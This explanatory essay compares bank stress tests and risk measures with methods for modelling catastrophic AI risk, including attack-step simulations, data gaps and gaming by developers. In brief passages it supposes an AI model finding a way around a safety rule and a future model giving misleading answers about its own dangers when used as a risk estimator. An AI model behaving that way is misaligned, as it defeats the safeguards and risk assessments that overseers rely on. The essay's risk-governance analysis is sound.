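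Suppose a bank has $10 billion in capital and $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, and must keep capital of at least 4.5 percent of those assets. If the scenario costs it $7 billion and the assets stay the same, its capital falls to 3 percent of them. The bank must find another $1.5 billion in capital, however unlikely its executives think the scenario is.

American regulators ran the first of these stress tests in early 2009. Feldberg (2024), a Federal Reserve analyst during the test, called it "a revelation and a revolution" in bank supervision, because supervisors had previously focused on a bank's condition at one point in time. Judge credits the test with giving the public credible information about the banks and helping the recovery.

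The test had unusual advantages. The crisis was already under way, so regulators could base the scenario on real events. Congress had also given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise money elsewhere. Judge regards this backing as critical, since regulators hesitate to publish bad news about banks unless they can contain the consequences. A Federal Reserve speech (2025) also says the government's support played a large part in the test's success. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the support.

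An AI regulator would need some equivalent of that money. It could publish a bad result more easily if it had the power to delay a release and the company could survive the delay.

A stress test designed in calmer times may be no harsher than the conditions its designers expect. UBS's own tests were too optimistic, and so was the official test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that financed much of the American mortgage market. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the supervisor had not updated the model's estimates and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies passed the test, and the government had to rescue them in 2008.

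Feldberg recommends making stress tests harsher when the economy is doing well, and using several scenarios. A test with only one scenario, in which interest rates fall, would not identify a bank that rising rates would ruin.

Banks also adapt to tests they can predict. If a bank knows the scenario and the regulator's model in detail, it can sell a holding that does badly in the test and buy one that is just as risky but does well. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, generally favours more disclosure but warns that too much can encourage this kind of strategic behaviour. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret for the same reason.

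### Fixed tests for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. All five industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

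Touzet and colleagues want fixed requirements for the worst AI risks too, but they explain why these would be hard to write. Engineers can list the serious accidents that might happen to a reactor and calculate how its parts would respond. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses for anyone to list every serious accident, and its developers don't design its inner workings part by part. The model may also find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. They conclude that the field needs provably safe AI systems, which remain a research goal.

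Some existing AI tests work like stress tests. When developers test a helpful-only model, they assume that every refusal has failed and ask how much harm the model could help someone do. They don't need to know how likely the refusals are to fail. But these tests measure the model's ability, whereas a bank's stress test estimates a monetary loss that the regulator can compare with the bank's capital.

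### Calculating harm step by step

To estimate harm, a developer has to model the steps between the AI system and the victim. Engineers have two standard ways to lay out these steps. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one event, such as the release of a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and branches forward according to whether each defence works.

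*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The method first uses past attacks without AI to estimate how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how much an AI model would change each estimate.

Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks each year. In each attempt, they have a 20 percent chance of finding a way in, a 25 percent chance of then avoiding detection and a 10 percent chance of then doing serious damage. The overall chance of success is 0.5 percent, so one attack a year succeeds on average. If each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model makes success at each step 1.5 times as likely, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.5³, to about $34 million,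 because the three increases multiply.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the method gives each one a range of values and simulates thousands of years, drawing new values each time. This produces a distribution of yearly damage, from which a developer could calculate a VaR or an expected shortfall in dollars, which safety benchmarks can't provide.

The simplest simulations draw each input independently, which can understate the risk. Suppose an AI model gives attackers either a 10 or a 50 percent chance of success at each of three steps, with both values equally likely. If the three values are drawn independently, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the three values are always equal, the average is 6.3 percent, more than twice as high.

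Modelling these connections takes many more estimates. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. A Bayesian network, another approach, shows the connections as arrows from causes to effects and gives each effect a table of probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table covering 1,024 combinations of those causes. Most current models treat inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

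### The data these models lack

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy, who found problems with every available source of data.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not the harm it could cause. To link the two, researchers in one study that Touzet and colleagues describe showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. They then asked the experts how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. A simulation can use these numerical estimates, but they are still opinions.

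It's often unclear from records of past attacks whether AI was involved, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. The records may also become less useful as attackers use AI more routinely, because researchers will find it harder to learn how successful the attackers would have been without it.

Few experts know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of experts, which costs little and has given plausible results. However, the estimates come from the same kind of system they are meant to assess. If a future model gave misleading answers about its own dangers, the risk estimate could be misleading too.

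Nobody can check the final result, and this is the most serious gap. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe haven't happened. Researchers can test some of the parts. In an uplift study, for example, they give novices access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at some stage of an attack, and compare this with what the experts predicted. A close match would support that estimate, but the list of steps could still be wrong, or the risk model could leave out a more dangerous route.

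Workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios. They also doubted that adding detail would help while the data are so poor, since a more detailed model can look more accurate without being so. Several simple models might be more useful. Even if two of them gave estimates of yearly damage that differed tenfold, both could still show the same safeguard preventing the most damage.

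### Which of the four failures remain

| | Calm data | Severity | Gaming | False comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | Fixed only if the data include a crisis | Mostly fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Bank stress test | Fixed if the scenario is harsh enough | Fixed for the chosen scenarios | Reduced if the regulator runs the model | Reduced if failure has a set consequence |
| AI scenario model | Partly fixed, using expert judgement | Fixed for the chosen scenarios | Not fixed | Possibly made worse |

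Expected shortfall accounts for the size of losses beyond the VaR threshold, which VaR ignores, but errors in the estimated losses still affect it. If JPMorgan's 2012 model had halved every loss it calculated, it would have halved the expected shortfall as well as the VaR. An AI developer could likewise lower its expected shortfall by choosing a more lenient judge to score its system's outputs.

A developer that builds its own scenario model would have even more freedom than a bank has with VaR. In the example with 200 attacks, the developer could cut the estimated damage by two-thirds by lowering each of the five inputs by 20 percent, a change that might be well within the experts' disagreement. Nobody could later detect the error by counting exceptions. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic models and outsiders to challenge those models with independent information.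 Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't audit a model it was paid to help build.

Better measures don't stop executives from ignoring bad results. At JPMorgan, a senior risk manager dismissed the result of a measure based on stressed markets. Official stress tests are harder to ignore, because a bank that falls short usually has to raise its capital whether or not its managers believe the scenario.

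A regulator could attach a similar consequence to an AI scenario model, but for now it should probably use the result only as a reason to hold back an AI system, not as a reason to release one. If the estimate is a lower bound, a result above the limit is a good reason to hold the system back, but when the result is below the limit, the scenarios that the estimate leaves out could still push the true risk over it.
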